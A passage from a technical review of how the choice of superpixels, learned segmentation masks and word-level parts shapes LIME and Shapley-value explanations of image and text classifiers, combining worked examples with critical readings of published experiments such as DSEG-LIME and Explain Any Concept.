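The conclusion is correct only without an intercept. When an intercept is fitted, rows that share no bin with the instance move one coefficient to zero and reverse the sign of the other, because these rows shift the intercept and the coefficients measure differences from it. Since lime fits an intercept, Garreau and von Luxburg's version applies to its explanations, and in that version outputs outside the bin affect the coefficients as much as those inside.

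The claim about edges is more accurate. If the sampled rows stay the same, moving an edge that doesn't border the instance's bin changes no presence vector and no output, so it can't change a coefficient. In lime, however, moving an edge changes the rows, because the program samples around the mean of each bin and a new edge changes those means. The effect will often be small. The edges around the instance matter most, but the model's behavior beyond them also matters.

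If the effect of one feature depends on the other, someone can change the coefficients by placing more rows in some cells than in others, without changing the model or the bins. Sokol and Flach warn that this makes it possible to manipulate an explanation.

### A superpixel adds up its pixels

For images, the simplest case is a model that multiplies every pixel value $x_u$ by a fixed number $\lambda_u$ and adds up the results. Let $\bar x_u$ be the fill at pixel $u$. When $h_x$ keeps or removes a superpixel, all its pixels switch together between $x_u$ and $\bar x_u$, so the output changes by a fixed amount:

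$$\beta_J = \sum_{u \in J} \lambda_u\,(x_u - \bar x_u).$$

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) proved in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that this is the coefficient of superpixel $J$. The output is already linear in the presence vector, so the surrogate reproduces it exactly and the distance weights do not affect the coefficient.

Opposite effects within a superpixel can cancel in its score. Suppose one superpixel covers a dog's ear, which adds 0.4 to the output for "dog", and a piece of a cat's tail behind it, which subtracts 0.4. The superpixel gets a score of 0, the same as a patch of empty sky. If the segmentation had separated the ear from the tail, their scores would have been +0.4 and −0.4. The cancellation cannot be detected from local fidelity, since R² is 1 with either segmentation.

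The formula also depends on the fill. Lime's default is to fill each superpixel with its mean colour. If a model outputs the average brightness of a greyscale picture, every $\lambda_u$ is the same. Replacing a superpixel with its mean colour doesn't change the average brightness, so every coefficient is exactly zero however the picture is divided. With a black fill, each superpixel would get a score for the brightness it contributes. But when Garreau and Mardaoui used a black fill to explain a linear model on a handwritten digit, an entirely black superpixel got a score of zero even though the model's $\lambda_u$ were large there.

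Neural networks are not linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui tested how well the formula carries over to them by replacing $\lambda_u$ with the model's gradient at pixel $u$, averaged along a straight path between the fill and the picture. Multiplying this average by $x_u - \bar x_u$ gives a known attribution method called integrated gradients, and summing the results over each superpixel gives an approximation to LIME. They compared the five highest-scoring superpixels from both methods on 1,000 pictures per model. The Jaccard overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on small images, 0.71 for a network of twelve layers, and 0.35 for Inception on full-size photographs, where chance would give about 0.05. The scores themselves often differed considerably. For a large network, the sum is therefore a rough guide to which superpixels score highly. The approximation fails for a random forest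 because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### Parts that matter only together

If a model needs two regions at once, their scores depend on whether the segmentation has joined them. Let $f(z) = z_1 z_2$, which is 1 when both parts are present and 0 otherwise, and let all four presence vectors be equally likely. The mean output is 0.5 when part 1 is present and 0 when it is absent, so part 1 gets a score of 0.5, and by symmetry so does part 2. The surrogate is off by 0.25 at each of the four vectors, and R² is 2/3. If one superpixel covers both regions, it gets a score of 1 and R² is 1.

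Garreau and Mardaoui proved the general version for a shape detector, a model that outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel gets 1. If it spreads over $p$ superpixels, each gets about $1/2^{p-1}$ under a wide weighting function, and all the others get about 0. Tests on a handwritten digit agreed with the formula. The table adds R² and the Shapley values for the same model, which are the scores KernelSHAP aims for:

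| Superpixels the shape spans | LIME score of each | Sum of LIME scores | R² | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Cutting an object into more pieces therefore lowers the score of each piece and, with three or more pieces, also lowers their sum. This can change the ranking. Suppose a model outputs 0.8 if a whole dog is visible and adds 0.2 if there is grass. If the dog is in one superpixel, LIME scores the dog 0.8 and the grass 0.2. If the dog is split into four superpixels, each piece scores 0.1 and the grass, still in one superpixel, ranks first. With Shapley values, each piece would tie with the grass at 0.2.

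The size of the pieces doesn't affect this calculation. If a superpixel's edge runs slightly inside the shape, so that a few of the shape's pixels fall into a second superpixel, the second superpixel gets 0.5 and the one with the rest of the shape drops from 1 to 0.5.

Separate scores also don't show how the parts combine. Suppose a different model outputs 1 if at least one of the two parts is present. Its mean output is 1 with part 1 present and 0.5 with it absent, so each part again scores 0.5, with an R² of 2/3. These scores are identical to those of the model that outputs 1 only when both parts are present, and only the intercept differs. The two models also have identical Shapley values. Joining the parts doesn't distinguish the models either, because the joined part scores 1 in both.

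Granularity also affects how many samples LIME needs. In Garreau and Mardaoui's theorem for images, the number of samples that guarantees a given precision grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies it by at least 128. This number is an upper bound, and they say it gives poor control when there are many superpixels. Their experiments matched the theory with only 1,000 samples.

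### Words without positions

For text, lime's default parts are distinct words. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) works out the resulting coefficients for models that check whether certain words are present. If the model checks for one word, that word gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0.

One of their example models outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review that contains all three words, and with a wide weighting function, their formulas give "food" about 0.7 and the other two about 0.2 each. This ranking is sensible because "food" is enough by itself, while the other two words must appear together.

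They also studied linear models that take TF-IDF values as input, which are high for words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. The explanation's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of its TF-IDF value and the model's weight for it. The factor exceeds 1 because the values are scaled to give every document vector the same length, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. Both kinds of model ignore word order, so scores for distinct words suit them well.

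Opposite effects of a repeated word can cancel in its shared score. In "The laptop is light, but the screen gives too little light", suppose the first "light" raises the output for "positive review" by 0.3 and the second lowers it by 0.3. The coefficient of "light" is then 0. The effects of the ear and the tail cancel in the same way, but occurrences of a word may be paragraphs apart.

Word order has no coefficient. Deleting words leaves the rest in their original sequence, so LIME never tests a different order. Suppose one model outputs 1 only if "dog" comes before "man", and another outputs 1 whenever both words are present. For the sentence "dog bites man", the two models give the same output on every text LIME can produce by deletion, so their explanations are identical even with unlimited samples. Yet the models would disagree about "man bites dog". Scoring each position separately doesn't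 change this, because LIME still only deletes words.

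## Experiments that swap superpixel algorithms

The effects described so far were calculated for models simple enough to solve on paper. For a trained image network, researchers can measure how the choice of superpixels affects the explanation by keeping the network and photograph fixed, changing the algorithm that draws the superpixels, and comparing the results. Most of these experiments draw on the same four algorithms: Quickshift, SLIC, Felzenszwalb's method and compact watershed.

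### How the four algorithms draw superpixels

Quickshift treats every pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for its colour and two for its position. It estimates the density around each point, which is high where many pixels are close by and similar in colour, and links each pixel to the nearest one with a higher density. It then cuts every link longer than `max_dist`, and each group of pixels that remain linked forms a superpixel.

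SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) starts from a requested number of superpixels, $k$. In a picture of $N$ pixels, it places $k$ centres on a regular grid with spacing $S = \sqrt{N/k}$. It moves each centre to the spot in its 3×3 neighbourhood where the colour changes least, which keeps centres off the edges of objects. Then it assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, comparing only centres whose search area of $2S \times 2S$ contains the pixel. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, give the distance as

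$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ the distance in pixels, and $m$ a compactness setting. Each centre moves to the average colour and position of its pixels, and SLIC repeats the assignment, usually for about ten rounds. At the end it attaches stray fragments to a neighbouring superpixel.

If 49 superpixels are requested for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, $S$ is 32. Suppose one pixel is 8 pixels from centre A, with a colour difference of 12, and 24 pixels from centre B, with a colour difference of 4. With the compactness $m$ set to 10, the distances to A and B are 12.3 and 8.5, so the pixel joins B, whose colour is closer. With $m$ set to 20, they are 13.0 and 15.5, so the pixel joins A, whose position is closer. High compactness therefore gives nearly square superpixels that follow the edges in the picture less closely.

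Felzenszwalb's method, which Pedro Felzenszwalb and Daniel Huttenlocher published in 2004, starts with every pixel as its own region. The algorithm goes through all pairs of neighbouring pixels, beginning with the most similar, and merges their two regions if the difference between the pair is not much larger than the differences already inside each region. The extra difference allowed is a setting called `scale` divided by the size of the region, so small regions merge easily and large ones need a close match. A clear sky may end up as one superpixel while a tree in front of it remains divided into dozens.

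Neubert and Protzel (2014), in *Compact Watershed and Preemptive SLIC*, introduced compact watershed, a modification of the older and very fast watershed algorithm. Watershed segmentation treats a picture as a landscape in which edges are ridges and even surfaces are valleys. Regions grow pixel by pixel from seeds on a regular grid, over the lowest ground first, until they meet another region. These regions are ragged and very unequal in size. Neubert and Protzel added distance from the seed to the penalty for including a pixel, which keeps regions compact where no strong edge stops them.

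The scikit-image example *Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms* runs all four algorithms on one photograph. The table combines the resulting segment counts with the settings listed in the *skimage.segmentation* documentation.

| Algorithm | Setting for the number of superpixels | Setting for size or shape | Superpixels in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | Indirect: `kernel_size`, `max_dist` | `ratio` (colour against position) | 695 |
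| SLIC | `n_segments`, approximate | `compactness` | 196 (250 requested) |
| Felzenszwalb | Indirect: `scale` | `min_size` (smallest allowed) | 194 |
| Compact watershed | `markers` (number of seeds) | `compactness` | 256 (250 requested) |

Swapping algorithms with settings like these also changes the number of parts, here by a factor of more than three. Any difference between the explanations could come from the number of parts, their shape, or both.

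Superpixel research offers little help in choosing an algorithm for explanations. Stutz, Hermans and Leibe (2016), in *Superpixels*, compared 28 algorithms on five sets of images, using measures such as boundary recall, the share of human-drawn boundary pixels that coincide with a superpixel's edge. More superpixels have more edges, which raises this share, so they summarised each algorithm's results over a range of superpixel counts. The comparison did not involve a classifier, and an algorithm that traces objects well can still put two things that a particular network treats differently into one superpixel.

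### An early test on malaria cells

Schallner and colleagues tested the four algorithms in LIME. They trained a network to recognise malaria in images of blood cells, and it reached a test accuracy of 96.4%. They selected 100 images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of the parasite, and the network detected 85 of them. For those 85, they used the Jaccard overlap to compare LIME's highest-scoring superpixel with an area that people had marked as relevant.

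| Segmentation | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Default Quickshift is the only row without tuning. Schallner and colleagues chose the settings for all the others to maximise this same overlap, and they don't mention using separate images for tuning. The gap between SLIC at 0.96 and default Quickshift at 0.52 therefore reflects both the choice of algorithm and the tuning. For Quickshift alone, tuning added 0.37, three times the gap between the best and worst tuned algorithms.

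The overlap itself is also a problem. A Jaccard overlap of 0.98 means that the superpixel and the marked area differ in only 2% of their combined area, or about four pixels for a mark of 200 pixels. Superpixels seldom fit a hand-drawn mark so closely, and an average of 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.006 would require such a fit on almost every cell.

Schallner and colleagues don't say whether pixels that lay outside both areas counted as agreement. If they did, high numbers are easy to get. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels and the mark covers 200 of them (these sizes are inventions, chosen to reproduce some of the published values):

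| Highest-scoring superpixel | Jaccard overlap | Agreement with shared background counted |
|---|---|---|
| 200 pixels, half of them on the mark | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 200 pixels, none on the mark | 0 | 0.96 |
| 5,000 pixels, including the whole mark | 0.04 | 0.52 |

If shared background counted as agreement, a small superpixel that misses the parasite would match SLIC's published score. The near-perfect averages make it likely that it did count, and the ranking may then mostly reflect the size of the superpixels. Schallner and colleagues describe compact watershed's superpixels as very small and even, and expect the algorithm to do worse where the relevant areas are large and uneven.

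The test supports the claim that the highlighted area depends heavily on the segmentation and its settings, but it gives no good reason to prefer compact watershed. The researchers planned a second test on stressed tobacco plants but dropped it because the classifier reached only 50% accuracy on the test images.

Segmentation settings can be tuned without human annotations. In *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases*, Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2020) explained a network that detects cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. Their earlier work had found that the segmentation strongly influenced LIME on these images, and that square grids broadly agreed with more elaborate algorithms but lost detail. They chose the three settings of Felzenszwalb's method with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best settings over many generations. The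 algorithm optimized for a high R², a high score for the top superpixel, and a small area for that superpixel.

The area goal is necessary because the other two favour large superpixels. If the whole image is one superpixel, R² is trivially 1, as with the two-part dog photograph, and the single score is the full difference between the outputs for the original and the blacked-out image. The genetic algorithm finds a set of segmentations that balance the three goals differently, and Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues average the explanations from all of them, so the result depends less on any one set of boundaries. However, the high scores in the average are weaker evidence than they look, because the search selected segmentations for having a high top score.

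### Segmentation against the choice of explainer

Pihlgren and Främling (2025), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method*, separated choices that users normally make all at once when they pick a package. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) An earlier version of the paper, *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024), lists the four components whose combinations they tested:

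- the sampling of the masks that decide which parts are hidden;
- the segmentation technique;
- smoothing, which makes the edges of a hidden part soft instead of sharp;
- the formula that turns the network's outputs into scores.

Most people distinguish these methods by their formulas. LIME fits a regression, while RISE averages the outputs over its masks, giving more weight to masks in which the pixel was visible. RISE also uses soft-edged masks, which leave pixels near an edge partly visible, so neighbouring pixels in the same segment can get different scores. In the 2024 version of their paper, Pihlgren and Främling reported that scoring pixels this way improved every method they evaluated. They credited only the soft edges in the earlier title and added the segmentation in the later one.

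The design suits the claim in the title if "method" means the formula. The researchers tested many combinations of the components, so they could tell whether a change in quality came from the segmentation or the formula, which they couldn't have done by comparing two complete packages.

The claim is less certain for a user who replaces one package with another, because packages also differ in how they sample. The change of sampler could matter more than the change of superpixels. The title names both sampling and segmentation as important but doesn't rank them, so it doesn't imply that segmentation matters most.

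Two explanations can also have the same quality score but highlight different regions, so changing the segmentation could change the explanation readers see even if it had little effect on quality.

### Few large superpixels or many small ones

Suppose a network classifies a skin lesion from a mark that covers 1% of the picture. If the picture has ten equal superpixels, the smallest area LIME can highlight is a tenth of the picture, and nine tenths of that area will be irrelevant. The reader can't tell whether the network used the mark, the skin around it or a hair that crosses the same superpixel. Evidence for and against the label may also cancel out in the same superpixel, as with the dog's ear and the cat's tail. Large superpixels may also fit objects poorly. According to *A comprehensive review and new taxonomy on superpixel segmentation* (2024), SLIC follows object boundaries less well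 when it draws fewer superpixels.

Smaller superpixels can isolate the mark, but each has a smaller effect on the output, which noise from random sampling can easily obscure. When every superpixel has a 50% chance of removal, as in lime, the standard error of a score is about $2s/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $s$ is the typical size of the surrogate's errors. This formula ignores the distance weights and assumes many more samples than superpixels. With $s = 0.1$ and lime's default of 1,000 samples, the standard error is about 0.006.

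A region with a score of 0.08 stands out clearly from that noise. If the region is cut into 16 pieces with equal, additive effects, each piece has a score of 0.005, which is less than the standard error. To measure each piece with the same relative precision as the whole region, lime would need 256 times as many samples, or 256,000. If the pieces matter only in combination, the scores shrink even faster, as they did for the shape detector.

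Both problems appear in *Interpreting anomaly detection of SDSS spectra* (2025), which applies LIME to spectra from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. A spectrum records light at each wavelength, so its segments are wavelength ranges instead of image regions. With very few segments, the explanations highlighted broad stretches of background light and missed specific features. With more than about 942, they became noisy. The researchers also compared 100, 1,000 and 5,000 samples for 77 equal segments and concluded that adequate sampling is essential to avoid artefacts.

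A final-year student project on brain scans, *Comparison of Segmentation Techniques for Enhancing LIME-Based Explainability* (2025), also recommends a moderate number of segments. Extra samples made local fidelity more stable, with diminishing returns. The project is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the calculation.

No single number of superpixels suits every picture, because the right size depends on the size of the evidence the network uses, which the analyst usually doesn't know beforehand. Fixing the settings doesn't fix the granularity either. In the survey of spectra, SLIC returned 1,058 segments although the researchers had set an upper bound of 943. *LIMEcraft* (2021) points out that noise in a picture also changes the sizes of superpixels, and therefore the areas LIME marks. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) likewise treats the number of superpixels in a document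 image as a result of both the image and the algorithm.

### Where newer comparisons disagree

*From Pixels to Perception* (2025) presents evidence that the choice of superpixel algorithm hardly matters. It describes P2P, an image classifier with built-in explanations that selects the superpixels relevant to each image. The researchers replaced SLIC with watershed, keeping the number of segments similar. On ImageNet-9, accuracy fell from 94.42% to 93.95%. Localisation, which measures how well the selection matches the object, fell from 69.25% to 67.70% on ImageNet-9 and stayed at about 47% on COCO-10. SLIC's other settings also had little effect as long as there were more than 20 segments.

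This seems to contradict the malaria test, but Schallner and colleagues let the number and size of superpixels vary freely, so much of the apparent effect of an algorithm may come from the sizes it produces. P2P also tolerates a change of superpixels better than LIME because it can adapt to them during training, whereas LIME usually explains a network that was not trained on pictures with superpixels missing. An average over a dataset can also stay the same while the selection changes in many pictures.

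*D-CRISP* (2025) compared masks for explaining object detectors, networks that both locate and label objects. Masks that combined random areas with segments gave clearly more faithful explanations than random masks. They also performed at least as well as purely segment-based masks and were much faster to generate. Following the boundaries in a picture therefore seems to help, but it may not be necessary in every mask.

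In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) explained a network that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen in CT scans for planning radiotherapy. They trained it on 32 patients and computed explanations for eight others. They divided the volume around a region of interest into whole organs, regular blocks of equal size, or hybrid parts, which were blocks cut along the borders of the organs. KernelSHAP removed a part by giving it the density of air.

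To evaluate the explanations, Brioso and colleagues removed parts from the highest score to the lowest, then in the opposite order, and tracked a summary of the network's output each time. They rescaled the two resulting curves to a range from 0 to 1 and measured the average gap between them. A larger gap means the explanation better separates important from unimportant parts. They repeated this for several summaries, including one that measures support for the area the network originally outlined and another that measures the false positives the network adds.

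| Division | Parts | Gap for the original outline | Gap for false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole organs | About 9 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Regular blocks | Several hundred | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Hybrid | Several hundred | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Regular blocks rank first for the original outline and last for false positives. With hybrid parts, the researchers found that different areas of one organ could influence false positives in opposite directions, which a single score for the whole organ would hide. This is the same cancellation as in the linear examples, but in a real network. Finer parts also took longer. An explanation took about one hour with whole organs and two and a half hours with regular blocks, because the researchers doubled the number of samples to 2,000 and could reuse fewer earlier results.

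Eight patients are too few to settle which division is best, and no clinicians judged whether the explanations were useful. The newer studies disagree on how much segmentation matters. Swapping the algorithm had little effect on P2P when the number of superpixels stayed similar, while Pihlgren and Främling rank segmentation as more important than the choice of explainer. For CT scans, the best division depended on which question was asked about the network's output.

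### Why scores across segmentations are hard to compare

Brioso and colleagues call comparisons between their three divisions "not entirely fair". A regular block can contain part of the lymph node or spleen that the network is supposed to outline. Removing the block removes that part of the target, so the score for the original outline drops sharply. This makes the explanation look good, but the drop shows only that the network can't outline something that is no longer there. The blocks also cover more of the volume than the organs do, so removing them all destroys more of the scan.

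Deletion scores have a similar weakness even when the target isn't an issue. If the dog photograph is split into two parts, the dog and its surroundings, removing the dog lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.10, and then removing the surroundings lowers it to 0.05. With each part counted as one step, the area under the deletion curve is 0.29. If the surroundings are instead cut into eight pieces, and the output falls evenly from 0.10 to 0.05 as they are removed, the area drops to 0.12 because the dog's removal takes up one ninth of the curve instead of half. That is a much better score, although the explanation contains no new information about the dog.

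Plotting the curve against the share of pixels removed corrects this distortion. If the dog covers a fifth of the photograph, the area is 0.16 with either division. But Brioso and colleagues plotted their curves against the share or number of parts removed, so their results can depend on how many unimportant parts a division contains.

The relative sizes of a superpixel and a marked area limit their Jaccard overlap. If the superpixel is four times as large as the marked area, the overlap can't exceed 0.25, even when the network relies on exactly the marked pixels.

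Researchers can reduce these problems by copying each superpixel's score to its pixels and then removing the same small blocks, in order of score, for every explanation. In a coarse explanation, however, hundreds of blocks will share a score, so the order among them is arbitrary. Requesting the same number of superpixels from each algorithm also helps, although Felzenszwalb's method can still return one huge superpixel and many tiny ones where SLIC returns parts of similar size.

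## Experiments with segments from learned segmentation models

The algorithms compared so far group pixels by colour and position, so they may split a spotted dog into a dozen superpixels. A learned segmentation model is a neural network trained on outlined objects, and it can return the whole dog as one segment. An explanation would then have fewer parts, so LIME could score them with fewer samples, and a reader could name each part. However, the classifier may not divide the picture into the same objects.

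### From masks to parts

Most of these experiments use Segment Anything (SAM), which Meta released in 2023. SAM takes a prompt, such as a point in the picture, and returns a mask, the set of pixels it assigns to the object at that point. *Region-Based Representations Revisited* (2024) describes how to segment a whole picture. A program prompts SAM with a grid of points, for example 32 by 32, keeps the masks with good scores for quality and stability, and discards near-duplicates.

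The masks can't serve as parts yet, because a pixel may lie in several of them or in none. Suppose one mask covers a dog and another covers its head. If the presence vector has a 0 for the dog and a 1 for the head, the head's pixels would have to be both removed and kept.

Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, introduced DSEG-LIME, a version of LIME that turns such masks into parts in four steps:

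1. Drop every mask smaller than 500 pixels.
2. For each pair of masks, compute the share of one that lies inside the other. If the share is above a threshold, the first mask becomes a child of the second in a tree.
3. Keep only the masks at the top of the tree.
4. Give every uncovered pixel to the nearest remaining mask.

Suppose SAM returns four masks for the dog photograph and none for the grass (the sizes are inventions):

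| Mask | Size in pixels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dog | 12,000 | Becomes a part |
| Head | 4,000, with 3,900 inside the dog | Becomes a child of the dog |
| Ball | 900 | Becomes a part |
| Collar tag | 300 | Dropped |

LIME now has two parts, the dog and the ball, and each includes the grass closest to it, so the grass gets no score of its own. If SAM had missed the snow in the wolf photographs in the same way, the snow around each wolf would have been grouped with the wolf, and the explanation could not have shown that the classifier relied on snow. SAM often outlines a lawn or a snowfield, but not reliably. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) reports that SAM's successor, SAM 2, left large portions of pictures unsegmented in automatic mode.

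Uncovered pixels can be treated in other ways, and the choice can greatly affect the results. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, the parts were boxes that a text-recognition system had drawn around the text on scanned pages, and LIME blacked out the boxes it removed. With the boxes as the only parts, the insertion score was 0.76 and the deletion score 0.03. When the researchers added the rest of the page as one more part, insertion fell to 0.18 and deletion rose to 0.36. Both scores got worse, although the boxes hadn't changed, probably mostly because blacking out everything between the boxes alters a page far more than blacking out one line of text.

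Where masks overlap, DSEG-LIME keeps the larger one. A program could instead paint the masks from largest to smallest, so that the head covers part of the dog and the "dog" part shrinks to the body. The same four masks would then give different parts and different scores.

DSEG-LIME can run a second round for users who want more detail. It takes the highest-scoring parts, adds their children from the tree, and runs LIME again. If the dog scores highest in the first round, its head can get a separate score in the second.

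### DSEG-LIME against superpixels

Knab and colleagues explained the predictions of EfficientNetB4, an image classifier, on 100 pictures, three of them synthetic. They compared SAM with the four classical algorithms, using 256 samples per explanation and filling each removed segment with its mean colour. They tuned the classical algorithms to return about as many segments as SAM, an average of 21 per picture. Each explanation highlighted at most three segments with scores well above average.

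The first two rows below count pictures out of 100, and higher counts are better in both. In the first, the researchers removed the highlighted parts and checked whether the predicted class changed. In the second, they kept only the highlighted parts and checked whether the class stayed the same.

| Measure, with standard LIME | SAM | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
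| Class changes without the highlighted parts | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
| Class survives on the highlighted parts alone | 77 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 79 |
| Incremental deletion (lower is better) | 1.12 | 0.81 | 1.57 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Share of the picture highlighted | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Seed noise (standard deviation of scores) | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Seconds per explanation | 28.5 | 16.1 | 28.6 | 15.9 | 15.7 |

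SAM does much better than the others in the first row, but watershed does slightly better in the second, with a smaller area. SAM also does worse than SLIC and watershed on incremental deletion, which removes parts one at a time until the class changes and measures the area under the curve. Seed noise is nearly the same for all five.

Knab and colleagues repeated the comparison with three variants of LIME that sample or fit differently. Most results hardly changed, but the incremental deletion score with SAM's segments dropped from 1.12 to between 0.44 and 0.50, better than every other algorithm. The variants made no such difference for the classical superpixels, and *Beyond Pixels* doesn't explain why standard LIME is the exception. Until someone explains it, neither the bad result nor the good ones are strong evidence about SAM's segments.

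### With equal numbers of parts

All the algorithms produced a similar number of parts, so that number doesn't explain the lead in the first row. The sizes of the parts can still differ, however. With 21 parts of equal size, three cover 14% of the picture. If a dog fills a quarter of the picture, three such superpixels can't cover all of it, and the classifier may still recognise what is left after they are removed. SAM can put the whole dog in one part, so highlighting that part is enough to remove it. The limit of three parts therefore favours object masks in this test, even if LIME identifies the relevant region equally well with either kind of segment.

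The second round of DSEG-LIME, which split the highest-scoring objects into their components, supports this reading. The number of pictures whose class changed fell from 72 to 45, still above the 39 for SLIC. The number that kept their class when only the highlighted parts were shown fell from 77 to 63, below the 74 for SLIC. The segments still came from SAM and the highlighted area was almost the same (0.16), so most of the advantage had come from treating objects as wholes.

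How often the class changes without the highlighted parts also depends on the classifier. The next table shows this for standard LIME on the same 100 pictures.

| Classifier | SAM | SLIC | Area highlighted with SAM | Area highlighted with SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 72 | 39 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-101 | 56 | 40 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| ViT-384 | 82 | 74 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| ConvNext | 67 | 64 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

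SAM leads for all four, by 3 to 33 pictures, and it highlights a larger area each time. Removing more of a picture is more likely to change the class, so the smallest leads may be due to area alone.

Two smaller comparisons, on 50 of the pictures, help to separate the effect of area from that of segment quality. With SAM 2, the highlighted area was close to SLIC's (0.16 of the picture against 0.15), but the class changed in 34 pictures, compared with 21 for SLIC. It is hard to attribute a gain of that size to such a small difference in area. With DETR, another learned model, the class also changed in 34 pictures, but the explanations highlighted 0.34 of the picture, and Knab and colleagues found that DETR's segments often failed to match recognisable objects. Large, crude segments can therefore do as well on this test as precise ones.

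The gains persist when the number of parts is equal, mainly on the test of removing the highlighted parts, but they shrink when the parts are smaller than whole objects. Pihlgren and Främling took a similar precaution by comparing a 7×7 grid with SLIC started from 49 centres, though their segments vary much less in size than object masks can.

With a similar number of segments, learned segments trace objects better than superpixels do. *Remote SAMsing* (2026) compared segments based on SAM 2 with SLIC and Felzenszwalb's method on aerial photographs, and on one dataset SLIC isolated only 2% of the cars. The comparison did not involve explanations, so it only confirms that the learned segments are object-like.

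People like such segments. Knab and colleagues asked 87 people, 59 of them recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, to rate five explanations for each of 20 pictures on a scale of 1 to 5. SAM's segments averaged 4.16, and the runner-up, Felzenszwalb's method, averaged 3.25. SAM's explanation got the top rating in 60% of cases. But participants were rating how well each explanation conveyed the predicted class, so a clean outline of an aeroplane would score well even if the classifier relied only on the tail.

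### Explain Any Concept

*Explain Any Concept* (EAC; Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) treats each SAM mask as one part of the image and estimates its Shapley value from 50,000 random samples. Running the classifier on that many images took over 24 hours for a single explanation, so EAC first trains a faster substitute for the classifier.

In EAC's surrogate, $f_{fc}(h(z))$, a small network $h$ turns the presence vector $z$ into the list of numbers that the classifier would compute just before its last layer. The classifier's own last layer, $f_{fc}$, then turns that list into class probabilities. EAC runs the classifier on a limited number of masked pictures and adjusts only $h$ until the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's. Unlike LIME, EAC can't explain a model that is available only through its outputs, because it needs a layer from inside the classifier.

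Sun and colleagues explained a ResNet-50 on pictures from ImageNet and COCO, two standard collections. The baselines ran on superpixels. (DeepLIFT is a method that traces the output back through the network's layers.)

| Score, in percent | EAC | LIME | DeepLIFT | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, ImageNet (higher is better) | 83.4 | 76.6 | 75.2 | 64.5 |
| Insertion, COCO | 83.4 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 54.6 |
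| Deletion, ImageNet (lower is better) | 23.8 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 26.6 |
| Deletion, COCO | 16.6 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 20.1 |

EAC scores best in every comparison, by a clear margin on insertion and a small one on deletion. The article calls DeepLIFT the runner-up on insertion, but LIME's reported score is closer to EAC's.

EAC changes the surrogate as well as the segments, so SAM may not explain all of its lead over LIME. When Sun and colleagues tested EAC with an ordinary linear surrogate and the same masks, its insertion score fell from 81.8 to 78.1 on ImageNet and from 87.1 to 74.9 on COCO. That loss is about half of EAC's lead over LIME on ImageNet and nearly three times its lead on COCO. This test isn't directly comparable with the one against LIME, since EAC's deletion score on ImageNet is 23.8 in one and 12.5 in the other, but the surrogate could still account for much of the lead. The main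 article also doesn't give the number of superpixels in the baselines, so we can't tell from it whether EAC would still lead with equal numbers.

A comparison by Knab and colleagues, using 50 pictures and a ResNet, supports the same conclusion. Removing the parts EAC highlighted changed the predicted class in 38 cases, against 27 for DSEG-LIME and 18 for LIME with SLIC. EAC's explanations covered 0.11 of the picture and DSEG-LIME's 0.25. Both methods get their masks from SAM, so this gap must come from how they use the masks. EAC was also slower, taking 327 seconds per explanation against 8 for DSEG-LIME.

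In EAC's small user study, six graduate students judged explanations for 200 pictures. Three students saw each picture and picked the most understandable of eight explanations. At least two of the three agreed on 184 pictures, and they chose EAC for 137 of those. DeepLIFT came second with 13.

### Shapley values on a tree of parts

DSEG-LIME uses its tree to choose which segments to score next, but it runs LIME separately in each round. Newer Shapley methods use the tree to calculate the scores themselves. They use the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. When a player is scored, every other group is either included or left out as a whole.

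In a tree where every part splits in two, the value of a part $T$ at depth $d$ is

$$\phi(T) = \frac{1}{2^d}\sum_{Q}\big[v(Q \cup T) - v(Q)\big],$$

where $v(Q)$ is the model's output when only $Q$ is visible. To find the sets $Q$, walk from the whole picture down to $T$. At every split, one half contains $T$, and $Q$ either includes the other half or leaves it out. This gives $2^d$ sets.

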